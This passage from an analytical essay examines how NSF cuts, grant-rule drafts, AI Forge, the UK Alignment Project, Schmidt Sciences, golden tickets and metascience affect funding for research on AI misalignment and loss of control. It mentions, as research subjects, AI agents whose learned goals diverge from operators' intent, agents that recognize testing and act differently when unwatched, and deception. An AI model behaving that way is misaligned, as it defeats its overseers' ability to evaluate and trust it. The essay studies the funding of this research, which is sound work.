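| Computing directorate, by early July | 838 | – | 474 |

The 2025 total was the lowest since 1985, according to *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026). That total is slightly higher than NSF's count of 8,377 competitive awards, perhaps because it can include some renewals and grants that moved between institutions. No final count for fiscal 2026 seems to have appeared, but 6,200 is probably close. Grant Witness's co-founder told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants by mid-September, and the fiscal year ended on September 30.

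In early July, computing awards were 43 percent below their usual number, and awards across NSF were 63 percent below. The computing figure may overstate the full-year shortfall, because NSF made more than half of its 2026 awards between early July and mid-September.

NSF awards have probably become much harder to win. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports more than 43,000 proposals a year and estimates that each takes 120 hours to prepare. If the number of proposals stayed at 43,000, the award counts above imply a success rate of about 26 percent in 2021–24, 20 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in 2026. Applicants would together have spent about 450 hours on proposals per award in 2021–24 and 830 in 2026. An alignment researcher who can get private money has less reason to apply at those odds.

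The losses were worst in the social sciences. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Nature story, reported that the social science directorate had made 84 awards by August 19, about 11 percent of its usual number, and none in economics. The hypothetical team that needed an economics program to fund its game theory would not have received that funding by then.

The same article attributes the overall drop mainly to $1 billion that NSF moved into a central account, out of reach of its core programs. An NSF employee said most of that money was for a program on major research challenges in areas including AI, so some of it might still reach AI researchers.

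Another cause was the way NSF pays for grants. In the memo, NSF told program officers to prefer paying grants in full at the start over paying them year by year. For example, a program with $10 million a year that makes three-year grants of $200,000 a year can start about 17 grants each year if it pays annually, because two-thirds of its budget goes to earlier grants. If it switches to paying new grants in full, it can start only about six in the first year and 11 in the second, before returning to 17 in the third. Part of the drop could therefore be temporary.

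NSF gave a more positive explanation. In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), England said the shutdown had affected the timing of awards, and that longer and larger awards would reduce researchers' administrative work. Only teams that win these awards would benefit. Decisions were also still slow under the new rules in July 2026, when one university told Agarwal's association that its successful NSF proposals had waited an average of 395 days.

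### Does scarcity make reviewers more cautious?

A shortage of money could hurt divisive proposals more than safe ones by raising the standard for funding. In the example with two reviewers, suppose a rich program funds anything that at least one reviewer likes, and a poor program funds only what both like. The divisive proposal's chance of funding falls from 75 percent in the rich program to 25 percent in the poor one, while the safe proposal's falls only from 99 to 81 percent.

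Program officers and applicants may also become more cautious. A program officer with three awards to make instead of six may avoid any choice that would be embarrassing to defend. Professors whose students depend on the next grant may propose more conventional work.

But scarcity could also help divisive proposals. A program that has money only for proposals with perfect scores will reject every proposal that reliably earns Very Good and fund any divisive ones that happened to draw two enthusiastic reviewers. The outcome depends on how NSF's staff and reviewers respond to the shortage, and nobody seems to have measured that.

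The available reports show that good reviews are no longer enough to secure an award. Agarwal writes that some universities received no new awards despite high scores, and Physics Today reports that program managers in the physical sciences had instructions to hold off on new grants, even for proposals that had passed review. Neither report shows that unusual proposals suffered more than conventional ones.

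A researcher could test whether scarcity makes selection more cautious by comparing funded and declined proposals from before and after the cuts, using university archives like those that Qian and colleagues used. The new review rules and the loss of staff would confound the comparison because they came at almost the same time as the cuts. But some directorates lost far more awards than others under the same rules. If unusual proposals fared worst in the directorates with the greatest losses, that would be reasonable evidence of the effect.

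### The draft rules of 2026

NSF also spent 2026 revising its general rulebook as the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*. NSF (2026) presented the June draft largely as a clearer version of the existing rules, but the draft also included some of the changes to federal grants that the White House budget office proposed in May.

Under the draft, each recommended award needed approval from "the NSF leadership official", a role it didn't define. The University of California (2026) asked NSF to define the role and to confirm that the official couldn't replace Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts with unpublished criteria. It also argued that rigid checklists and short-term policy preferences are a poor way to judge high-risk ideas, an argument that would apply to most research on future AI systems.

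NSF received more than 3,200 comments and issued a revised draft in late October. According to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), recommendations would now go to a "supervisory senior scientist" from the program's leadership. That sounds much closer to the traditional approval by a division director, but it may not end the Chief Science Officer's sign-off, because that sign-off comes from the executive order.

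NSF removed the provisions based on the budget office's proposal, but this may only delay them. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported in November that NSF will consider related changes once the budget office issues its final rule, and that Congress has blocked further action on that rule only until December 11.

FASEB thanked NSF for no longer listing "changes in priorities" as a reason to end a grant, but pointed out that existing federal rules allow termination for that reason if the terms of the award permit it. It also warned that the draft refers to the federal rules without specifying a version. If the budget office finalizes its changes to those rules, the changes could apply to NSF grants even if NSF takes no further action.

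Long projects on loss of control would be at particular risk of early cancellation, because one administration may see the subject as urgent and the next as science fiction. Describing the same work as testing AI agents might reduce that risk, so researchers could have a reason to avoid mentioning catastrophe even after convincing the reviewers. Comments on the revised draft closed on November 27. The two-review minimum stays in force until NSF issues a final version.

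## Funders that name misalignment and loss of control

Some funders openly ask for research on misaligned AI, so their applicants have little reason to disguise a worry about catastrophe as one about reliability. NSF helped create one such program in 2026 with the defense research agency DARPA. The UK government runs another, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, runs a third. If researchers apply to these programs in large numbers but rarely seem to win NSF grants for similar work, the wording of NSF's calls or the views of its reviewers may be part of the reason.

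### A topic set from above

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026. It will pay university teams to study interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (making sure a model does what people intend) and adversarial robustness (protecting a model from attack).

The White House had chosen these three subjects almost a year earlier, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan, quoted in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), called for DARPA to lead a program on them in collaboration with NSF and a federal AI standards center. In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They drew on the workshop, the plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan to write 15 challenges, five for each subject. DARPA doesn't mention any university researchers at the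 workshop, although universities will do the work.

Researchers suggested AI safety to NSF's technology directorate in 2022, but the directorate chose other topics. It now represents NSF in AI Forge. Its staff may have come to take the subject more seriously since then, but the White House's instruction would be enough to explain the change.

DARPA and NSF plan to revisit the challenges every six months. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges in four areas. The new area, AI assurance, is about justifying continued trust in a system, and one of the control challenges now concerns AI that does research autonomously. Frequent revision helps the program keep up with new models, but the agencies may drop a challenge before a doctoral student recruited to work on it finishes the first year.

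### Who picks the projects and what they pay

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's website, a university sends Riverside a five-page abstract. A governing council chooses teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council.

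AI Forge's process doesn't include an NSF panel, so it is no evidence of how NSF's ordinary reviewers would treat the same proposals. The website doesn't name the council's members, but 11 of the 13 government sponsors listed there are military or intelligence bodies.

In *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked universities about their capabilities and planned several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for up to a year. The organizers capped budgets in the first cycle at $1.5 million, nearly eight times what an average NSF grant pays in a year. The cap excludes computing. Applicants estimate the credits they need for commercial models and cloud computing separately from their main budget, so a team could test a leading model for rare failures without giving up a salary to pay for it. But credits alone wouldn't let the team examine the model's internals, and the first cycle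 offered only cloud access.

In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. The first cycle has closed, and neither agency seems to have announced any winners.

Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so most of the competition may take place inside universities. If 65 universities apply, each picking from four interested teams, and the council funds five projects, a team's chance of funding is about 2 percent. The universities themselves eliminate three-quarters of the teams before the council sees any abstracts. A dean who has to choose between a project on deceptive AI and one on protecting military software from hackers may well choose the second for a program with these sponsors, and nobody outside the university would know.

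### Misalignment as a security problem

DARPA's report is much more direct about misalignment than NSF's calls have been. It warns of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent", and of capable agents that recognize when they are being tested. It calls for ways to probe for deception and to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. The hypothetical study of whether models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching, including its search for very rare failures, would fit this request with little rewording.

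The report also describes the work on control as groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is close to saying that people could lose control of them. NSF's announcement of the program repeats that phrase but doesn't mention misalignment or deception. The phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear in either document.

One of the main obstacles to such work in merit review is that an NSF reviewer may find the idea of an AI system turning against its operators far-fetched. The security framing removes this obstacle because a team can propose to contain a hostile agent without persuading anyone that hostile agents will appear. Security engineers routinely plan for an untrustworthy component without estimating how likely it is to misbehave, and DARPA applies the same principle to AI agents.

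Alignment researchers, military officers and AI companies can therefore support the same program for different reasons. The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* passed DARPA's request on to alignment researchers and described the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into "government and military applications". DARPA's program page, *AI Forge*, offers AI companies a way to gain "national security credibility".

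### What the security framing leaves out

DARPA defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, and in this program the humans are mostly military and intelligence operators. A model that reliably helped its operators do something terrible would meet that definition. A researcher mainly worried that a small group will use obedient AI to seize power would find little to apply for.

The program also assumes that the military will adopt more capable AI, and aims to speed up that adoption. DARPA holds that for systems that keep learning after deployment, "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks how to secure them. A researcher who suspected that the risks were greater could study particular dangers, but would have trouble getting money to investigate whether to build such systems at all.

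Purely theoretical work is also unlikely to fit. DARPA wants researchers to measure interpretability against "mission-relevant benchmarks", and every project has to end in a demonstration after 12 months. A theorist trying to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction would need far more time than that and might have nothing to demonstrate by the deadline. The $1.5 million would also be far more than the theorist needed.

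Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. A professor on a work visa can take part with approval, but can apply with their own idea only if an eligible colleague agrees to lead the project. NSF's usual competitions have no such rule.

### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. New partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, later brought the total to £27 million. The institute counts keeping AI "under human oversight and control" as part of alignment research, along with getting it to do what people want without doing harm. Applicants don't have to defend that definition, or the idea that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, because the institute states both itself.

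UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and invited 101 full proposals. Its staff helped these applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change" (how the research would lead to safer AI). Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

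At most 7.5 percent of the original applicants succeeded, about half the success rate that recent award counts imply for NSF in 2026. But 59 percent of those who reached the full application won. Teams whose ideas didn't appeal to the institute therefore found out before writing a full proposal, and the others got help with the part that NSF's reviewers would find hardest to judge.

The institute's announcement doesn't give the size or length of individual grants. If the whole £27 million had gone to the first 60 projects, the average grant would have been £450,000. The true average is presumably lower, because the institute planned another round.

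The winners come from fields as different as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. The hypothetical team with a game theorist has a similar subject, and at NSF it would probably have needed an economics program to share the cost.

### Schmidt Sciences

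*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda for its program of the same name, uses misalignment as its "unifying lens". The program's first aim is to characterize and forecast misalignment in frontier models, and another is to oversee AI with superhuman abilities. These aims are not clear from the program's name, which sounds like research on making present-day systems fair and reliable.

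The agenda addresses the objection that nobody can study systems that don't exist yet. It says that most research on supervising more capable AI has been theoretical, but that models are now good enough for useful experiments. It also invites researchers to build simplified models that reliably misbehave and to study the misbehavior under controlled conditions. An NSF reviewer might treat the use of such stand-ins as a weakness in the plan.

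Applicants could request either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for one to three years, according to *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Oregon State University's summary of the call. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants, and it preferred collaborations between several labs. Experts from universities, industry and nonprofits informed the agenda, but neither the agenda nor the university's summary identifies the reviewers.

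A third page, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists the titles of 47 projects, including "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models". The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behavior when they know someone is observing them, so the project appears to study almost the same question as the invented team's.

None of the 47 project titles mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. One mentions deception and four mention alignment. Some of these projects may predate the 2026 agenda, and many may have nothing to do with catastrophe. But if titles rarely use such words even at a funder that asks about misalignment, their absence from titles in NSF's 2023 program is weaker evidence of reframing or rejection than it first appears.

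### What 800 applications can show

The three programs differ in more than their wording:

| | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Science of Trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governing council | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Not stated |
| How it describes the problem | Learned goals that diverge from operators' intent | AI that might not stay under human control | Misalignment, including in superhuman AI |
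| Size of grants | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle | At most £450,000 on average | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million |
| Length | 12 months | Not stated | 1 to 3 years |
| Known interest | 129 institutions | More than 800 applications | Not stated |

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, which is the best evidence of demand. A lack of academic interest therefore probably doesn't explain why NSF has made so few awards on loss of control, although the applications show interest in alignment as a whole. Some applicants could also apply to NSF, since two of the three projects the institute describes in detail are led from American universities. AI Forge's 129 institutions are weaker evidence, because joining requires little of a university and many may be more interested in defense money than in alignment.

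The institute doesn't say how many applicants were American. If a quarter were, their 200 applications would equal less than half a percent of the roughly 43,000 proposals NSF receives in a year. If all 200 had gone to NSF and succeeded at its 2026 rate, about 28 would have been funded. That is too few to affect NSF's overall figures, but someone reading award abstracts could notice them if the abstracts described the work in the same terms.

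Naming the problem probably also matters. A funder that names misalignment has already decided that it is worth preventing, so its reviewers can concentrate on whether a project would help without having to settle how likely a disaster is. The funder can also recruit reviewers who accept that premise. Some of them may be too generous to weak research on a subject they care about, although the Alignment Project's low success rate suggests that its reviewers were selective.

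It is impossible to tell from the applications how much of the demand was due to the wording, because the Alignment Project also offered a short first application and help with the full one. A researcher might have chosen the UK program just to save time. The institute would probably have received fewer applications if it had used the same wording with NSF's procedures.

Applicants may also have reworded their research to suit these funders. Mathematicians have as much reason to describe unfinished work on a theorem as alignment research when applying to the UK institute as alignment researchers have to describe their projects as reliability testing when applying to NSF. One of the featured projects, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, concerns a method of training AI models with more predictable results. The team will test whether the method can steer models toward better-aligned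 behavior. It will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, so the same project could be submitted to a funder with no interest in alignment.

Such rewording can be honest, because the institute wants people from other fields to apply their tools to alignment, and they have to describe those tools in new terms to do so. It also makes the number of applications a poor measure of how many researchers worry about losing control of AI. Still, if three-quarters of the 800 applications were old projects with new introductions, the other 200 would be more than three times the number of grants.

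The institute could ask its American applicants whether they had ever sent a similar project to NSF, and what they called it. If most had never tried, more sympathetic reviewers at NSF wouldn't have helped them. If many had, the two versions of each proposal would show what the researchers changed, and NSF's decisions would show whether the changes had worked.

### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

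The wording of a federal call for proposals has been a less reliable sign of its motive since September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, such as a spam filter.

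In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, and the word used to be one of the clearest signs that a document was about catastrophic risk. Suppose agencies issue 500 calls on AI, five of which concern systems more capable than people. Before the order, a search for the word might have found little besides those five. If every agency complied, a search that ignored spacing would find all 500, and only 1 percent of the results would be relevant.

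Spelling partly solves this, because the order uses "Super Intelligence" and the industry usually writes "superintelligence". But people mix them up, and Newsweek's headline about the order used the industry's spelling. Agencies don't follow the order consistently either. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 listed projects still had "AI" in their descriptions. AI Forge's website also mixes the terms. It still lists AI control and AI assurance as research areas, but the federal standards center that helped plan the program is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

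The definition could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on November 28, and about a week later Giella still gave the order's original definition.

The order doesn't bind universities, but applicants tend to copy a funder's language, and Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". A proposal on the safety of Super Intelligence might now concern machines that outthink their developers or ordinary software, such as a bus scheduler. A researcher worried about such machines could benefit a little, since the term no longer makes a proposal sound like science fiction. But the researcher would have to describe the system, for example as AI whose work its supervisors can't check, so that reviewers knew which kind was meant.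 Someone searching NSF's awards for such projects would have to look for similar descriptions, and couldn't compare counts of the term from before and after the order.

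## Golden tickets and the Office of Metascience

A funder that explicitly supports misalignment research can pick reviewers who accept that the problem is real. An ordinary NSF panel may include only one such reviewer, whose support counts for little if the others find a proposal far-fetched. A golden ticket would let that reviewer get the proposal funded, or at least advanced, against the panel's consensus. NSF's leaders promised in September 2026 to experiment with golden tickets, and the agency is setting up an Office of Metascience to study such changes.

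### How a ticket rescues a divisive proposal

Averaging scores favors a proposal with three 4s over one with two 5s (Excellent) and a 1 (Poor). Suppose the first proposal is on software testing and the second is on loss of control. If each reviewer has a golden ticket, either of the two who gave the second proposal a 5 can use theirs on it, and the third reviewer can no longer block it.

A golden ticket's value depends on its rules. One kind funds the proposal outright. A weaker kind only advances it, for example by guaranteeing a panel discussion for a proposal that would otherwise have been triaged out, and the program officer can still decline it.

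If the funder's minimum standard is that no reviewer has graded the proposal Poor, the skeptic can still veto it, so the ticket is useless in this example. A better rule would have reviewers judge separately whether the experiment could answer its question. A reviewer who thinks loss of control is science fiction could still judge that fairly.

A funder also has to limit the number of tickets. If ten panelists each have a ticket that guarantees funding and the program can make only eight awards, tickets could use up all the money before the panel discusses anything. Giving the whole panel a single ticket avoids this, but the panelists would again need consensus to use it.

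The last choice is when reviewers use their tickets. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes "postal" tickets, which reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions, from "panel" tickets, which they use during or after the discussion. Nobody can talk a reviewer out of an unusual choice made with a postal ticket, but the reviewer may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. A reviewer with a panel ticket can see which proposals need it, but may be discouraged from using it on learning that everyone else dislikes their choice.

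### Denmark's decisive votes

The best-documented golden tickets are those of the Villum Experiment, a program of Denmark's private Villum Foundation that made its first awards in 2017. *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem "unripe, too risky and even naive". The grants are worth up to 2 million kroner (roughly $300,000) for up to two years, similar in size and length to an EAGER.

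Under the Villum Foundation's review rules, three reviewers rate each proposal for originality, potential impact and suitability for the program. They all work outside Denmark, don't know who wrote the proposal, and must not contact one another. Each reviewer has one "decisive vote" for a truly extraordinary proposal. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, along with those that have the best reviews overall.

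These are postal tickets with no minimum score, so a hostile reviewer can't block one. As safeguards, staff check eligibility at the start, and staff and a working group screen applicants' CVs at the end and disqualify anyone who fails, according to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*. The 2025 panel had 21 reviewers, so they could cast at most 21 decisive votes.

There is very little evidence on how well this works. The foundation gave Aarhus University a grant to study the program's effects on research. According to the university, researchers on the wider project interviewed 24 grant recipients about whether the program gave them room to take risks. Interviews with recipients can't show which ideas the program missed. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines how men and women fared in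 the competition, rather than whether tickets find better science. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the later results of projects that won through a decisive vote and projects that won on their scores.

Feliciani points out that few tickets change a decision, so a funder may need many years to collect enough cases for such a comparison. Suppose one in ten ordinary projects and one in five rescued projects produce something important. A study would need about 200 projects of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the reviewers cast all 21 votes every year and 8 of them go to proposals that would have won anyway, the foundation would need about 15 years to fund 200 rescued projects.

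Even then, the Villum Experiment also hides applicants' names and prevents reviewers from conferring, and either departure from ordinary review could affect which projects win. A fair test of tickets would hold those features constant and give tickets to only some panels. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation also uses tickets in at least some of its calls, according to Feliciani.

### NSF's unpublished pilot

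The idea reached NSF by early 2023. An essay from the Good Science Project quotes a report that NSF was considering a pilot in which each reviewer could overrule colleagues once per funding cycle. NSF also brought in the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to propose and help develop tests of new ways to fund high-risk research.

It is unclear whether NSF went on to launch a golden ticket experiment. *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, says that NSF and the Institute for Progress had launched one, but were running it privately and might not publish the results. Feliciani, however, describes NSF as still working toward tickets, and as of October 2025 knew of no public reports on its progress.

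In July 2026 the idea became White House policy when *Science*, a report by the president's science adviser subtitled "A New Golden Age" (Kratsios, 2026), recommended tickets as one of several alternatives to consensus review. Kratsios praised the Danish program and wrote that NSF had "begun piloting golden tickets" in its technology directorate. His only source for the pilot is a 2023 *Nature* news story whose headline describes tickets as "on the cards". COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* repeats that the pilot is under way but adds no details.

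NSF's own wording is vaguer. In its announcement of the August 2026 funding calls, as quoted by the University of Kentucky, NSF said it was piloting ways to "surface unconventional proposals" that consensus panels might not advance. On September 10, Stone wrote that NSF "will experiment" with golden tickets, among other methods. So some pilot probably exists, but NSF doesn't seem to have published how many tickets it issued, what they allowed, or whether anyone has used one.

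Stone's description leaves most of the design open:

| Choice | Villum Experiment | Stone's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a ticket | Every reviewer | "Individual reviewers" |
| How many | One each | Not stated |
| When they use it | Before knowing others' opinions | Not stated |
| What it does | The foundation tries to fund the proposal | The reviewer can "champion" the proposal |
| Minimum quality | Eligibility check and CV screening | Scientific rigor, for every funded proposal |

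A pilot in the technology directorate would also do little for alignment researchers in the meantime, because most of them would apply to the computing directorate, which runs Robust Intelligence.

### Friends, public money and safe favorites

The most obvious danger is favoritism, since a reviewer could use a ticket on a friend, a former student or anyone whose success helps the reviewer's own line of work. Feliciani replies that personal preferences can also affect ordinary scores. That is true, but with three reviewers, one inflated score counts for only a third of the average, while a ticket that guarantees funding needs no support from anyone else.

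Villum's precautions are a stronger answer, though NSF would have trouble copying them. NSF asks reviewers to judge the team's qualifications, so they have to know who is on the team. Foreign reviewers would help, but alignment is a small field internationally, and the person most likely to champion a proposal on scheming may well have met the applicants at a conference. NSF could ask the ticket holder to declare any connection to the applicants and explain the choice in writing. Feliciani suggests asking why the ticket holder expects the panel to reject the proposal and why the proposal deserves funding anyway.

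Critics can also object that tickets weaken accountability, because one person who isn't a public official can spend public money against expert advice. Kratsios makes the same objection to review panels, calling the panel a "convenient liability shield" that lets an agency attribute its decisions to the scientific community so that no individual has to answer for them. A ticket at least makes one person responsible for a choice. But NSF keeps its reviewers' names confidential, so only the agency could hold that person to account, unless it published the justifications without names for outsiders to judge.

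NSF's staff would also still make the final funding decision, so a golden ticket at NSF can only be the agency's promise to follow a reviewer's choice. A ticket could get a proposal on loss of control past a hostile panel, but a senior appointee could still reject it for not fitting the agency's priorities.

Reviewers may also use their tickets on safe favorites. Other reviewers can often see the merits of a colleague's favorite proposal, and a cautious reviewer may prefer to back a likely success. If 40 percent of favorites would have won anyway, 40 percent of the tickets change nothing. Reviewers could instead submit a sealed list of three choices before the discussion, and the funder could apply the ticket to the first one that would otherwise lose. If each choice had a 40 percent chance of winning anyway and the outcomes were independent, only about 6 percent of tickets would have no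 effect, and no reviewer would have to defy the panel in person. The list doesn't help if all three choices are conventional work that narrowly missed the cutoff.

Some researchers doubt that tickets are the best tool. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argues that they add individual discretion without fundamentally changing how peer review works, so every proposal that nobody champions faces the same process as before. Feliciani suggests that a separate panel for novel work, or a lottery, might suit a funder whose main aim is to support risky research. At a National Academies workshop, Tilghman reported on an expert panel's conversations with research agencies around the world and recommended both tickets and a simpler method, looking closely at proposals whose scores vary widely. NSF's program officers could do that now, without any new power. They would then look closely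 at the loss-of-control proposal with two 5s and a 1, though a skeptical program officer could still decline it.

### Who would use a ticket on AI risk?

A ticket can rescue a proposal about loss of control only if someone who reads it takes the risk seriously. The table shows the chance that at least one reviewer does. The shares of reviewers who take it seriously are made up, because nobody seems to have surveyed NSF's reviewers on this, and the calculation assumes that NSF picks reviewers independently of their views.

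| Share of eligible reviewers who take the risk seriously | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

If the share is 5 percent, a panel of five includes at least one such person about 23 percent of the time. The chance that such a person reads a given proposal is often lower, because not everyone on the panel reads it. With NSF's new minimum of two reviews, that chance could be as low as 10 percent.

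Even so, that is much better than the proposal's chance without a ticket. If two reviewers must both favor the proposal, and only those who take the risk seriously would, it succeeds 0.25 percent of the time. A ticket that guarantees funding could raise this to about 10 percent if a sympathetic reviewer always used it on this proposal.

They often wouldn't choose it, because they would have other proposals to consider and might find this one badly designed. If they chose it half the time, its chance of being funded through a ticket with five reviewers would be about 11 percent. That is slightly below the 14 percent success rate that recent award counts imply for NSF as a whole in 2026, so a team would still do a little better by presenting its study as an improvement to AI testing, if that version did as well as the average proposal. The ticket would offer the better chance if more than about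 6 percent of reviewers took loss of control seriously.

So tickets could reduce reframing, because a team would have a reason to write for its most sympathetic reviewer instead of its most skeptical one. The effect might be small, though, because a reviewer who worries about scheming would probably recognize a study of unwatched models however it was described. That reviewer could champion the tamer version, which would also get decent scores from the other reviewers.

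The program officer's choice of reviewers matters more than the golden ticket. A program officer who deliberately invites one person who works on alignment can raise the chance of a sympathetic reviewer from 23 percent to nearly 100 percent. Inviting only software engineers would break no rule, but it could make the ticket useless for AI safety proposals.

### What the Office of Metascience has started

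Metascience is the study, often by experiment, of how science is funded and done. In the July report, Kratsios called for a metascience unit in every federal science agency. Each would report directly to the agency's head and have the authority to require program offices to join experiments. Without that authority, he warned, the units would turn into "compliance operations producing reports". One example he gave of such an experiment is a trial at NIH that would randomly assign review panels to use golden tickets or not, then compare the novelty and citations of the projects they funded.

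Agencies had 90 days, until about October 19, to submit plans for carrying out the report's recommendations, according to the University of Washington (2026). In September, Stone referred to "our new Office of Metascience" and promised that it would expand what works and retire what doesn't. On October 8, NSF announced that it was establishing the office as a testbed for new review and funding methods.

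So far the office has more plans than results. It sits in the director's office, as Kratsios wanted, and on its *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* page, NSF promises to share the office's experiments and findings publicly, which would improve on the earlier ticket pilot. In October, NSF had not yet advertised for someone to run the office. NSF and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, have agreed to look for joint projects. NSF also designed many of its August calls to allow structured experiments on features such as review methods and award length, but it doesn't seem to have published a protocol for any of these experiments. It is also unclear whether the office can require a reluctant program to take part.

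Besides golden tickets, Stone named two methods NSF would try. One is distributed review, in which the applicants to a program review one another's proposals. If 50 teams apply and each reviews six others, every proposal gets six reviews and NSF doesn't have to recruit reviewers. That would ease its shortage of reviewers, though Stone's stated reasons are to reduce administrative work and reach decisions faster. Britain's Metascience Unit, founded in 2024, has already reported on the method, according to Kratsios.

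For alignment researchers, distributed review would work best in a narrow call, where all the reviewers would have applied to study misalignment themselves and would not need convincing that it matters. In a broad program like Robust Intelligence, most reviewers would work on robots, vision or language and would be competing for the same money. A funder could discourage them from marking down rivals by rewarding those who give scores that match everyone else's. But this would penalize a reviewer who is alone in favoring a proposal, the person a golden ticket is meant to empower.

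The other method is to develop measures of novelty, which NSF could use to find unusual proposals that reviewers undervalue. One such measure is the count of keyword pairs that Boudreau and colleagues used. It might favor a project that combines game theory with the philosophy of mind, but it would do less for the study of unwatched models, which applies ordinary methods to a subject AI companies now write about regularly. Applicants could also game a published measure by adding unusual terms.

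Researchers outside NSF worry that the office could threaten peer review and open grants to political interference, according to *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026). Mary Feeney, a former director of NSF's program on the science of science, told Zhang that many people at NSF probably want such an office, but it has to be "independent and trusted" and not serve a political agenda.

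The worry is reasonable, because an administration could move money toward favored subjects by calling the change a trial, giving golden tickets to sympathetic reviewers and never reporting the outcome. Research on loss of control could gain or lose funding, depending on who was in charge. NSF would make such abuse much easier to spot if it published the design of each trial before it started, including how it would choose reviewers and judge success.

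### The missing measure of good science

To judge success, NSF has to be able to recognize good science. Faherty argues that most proposed reforms of NSF are currently impossible to judge, because there is too little research on science funding and no rigorous, widely accepted way to measure the quality of scientific work. Faherty wants NSF to put far more money and effort into metascience and welcomes the new office as a step toward that.

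In a trial like the one Kratsios describes, citations could make a successful alignment project look like a failure, because a method that lets a company catch a dangerous model before release might appear in two papers with few readers. Novelty is an even weaker test of golden tickets. Reviewers are supposed to use them on unusual proposals, so a rise in novelty would only show that the reviewers had followed instructions. If the office expands the funding methods that score well on these measures, it could retire the ones that help alignment research most.

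Faherty also strongly supports most of the White House report's recommendations, which is in tension with the view that nobody can yet judge most reforms. There is less tension in supporting the recommendation to run experiments, since a person can support an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. The case for adopting golden tickets widely is weaker. For example, Kratsios writes that they tend to attract better reviewers, but he cites no evidence.

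Even without a measure of quality, NSF could use its own records to run three of Feliciani's tests of a ticket scheme within a year or two: whether reviewers use their tickets, whether they use them on proposals that would otherwise lose, and whether the rescued proposals differ from the rest.

NSF would need longer to find out whether tickets help research on loss of control in particular. Suppose 50 panels with tickets each review 20 proposals, and one proposal in 200 is openly about loss of control. The panels would see only five such proposals, and if each had an 11 percent chance of being rescued by a ticket, tickets would rescue about half a project on average. NSF could get an answer sooner by studying applicants. It could offer tickets in some programs and not others, announce this before the deadline, and compare how openly researchers in each group wrote about the risks that worried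 them.

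## Grant lotteries and fast grants

A golden ticket helps a proposal on loss of control only if one of its reviewers takes the risk seriously. In a partial lottery, the funder screens proposals for quality and then draws some or all of the winners at random, so a proposal has a chance even if every reviewer found it merely acceptable. Fast grants use a shorter review, in which funders decide on a short application in days or weeks.

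### A draw for the middle group

Suppose a program receives 100 proposals and has money for 20 awards. It funds the 10 that reviewers rate highest, rejects the bottom 50, and chooses 10 of the remaining 40 by lottery. Each of those 40 has a 25 percent chance of being funded.

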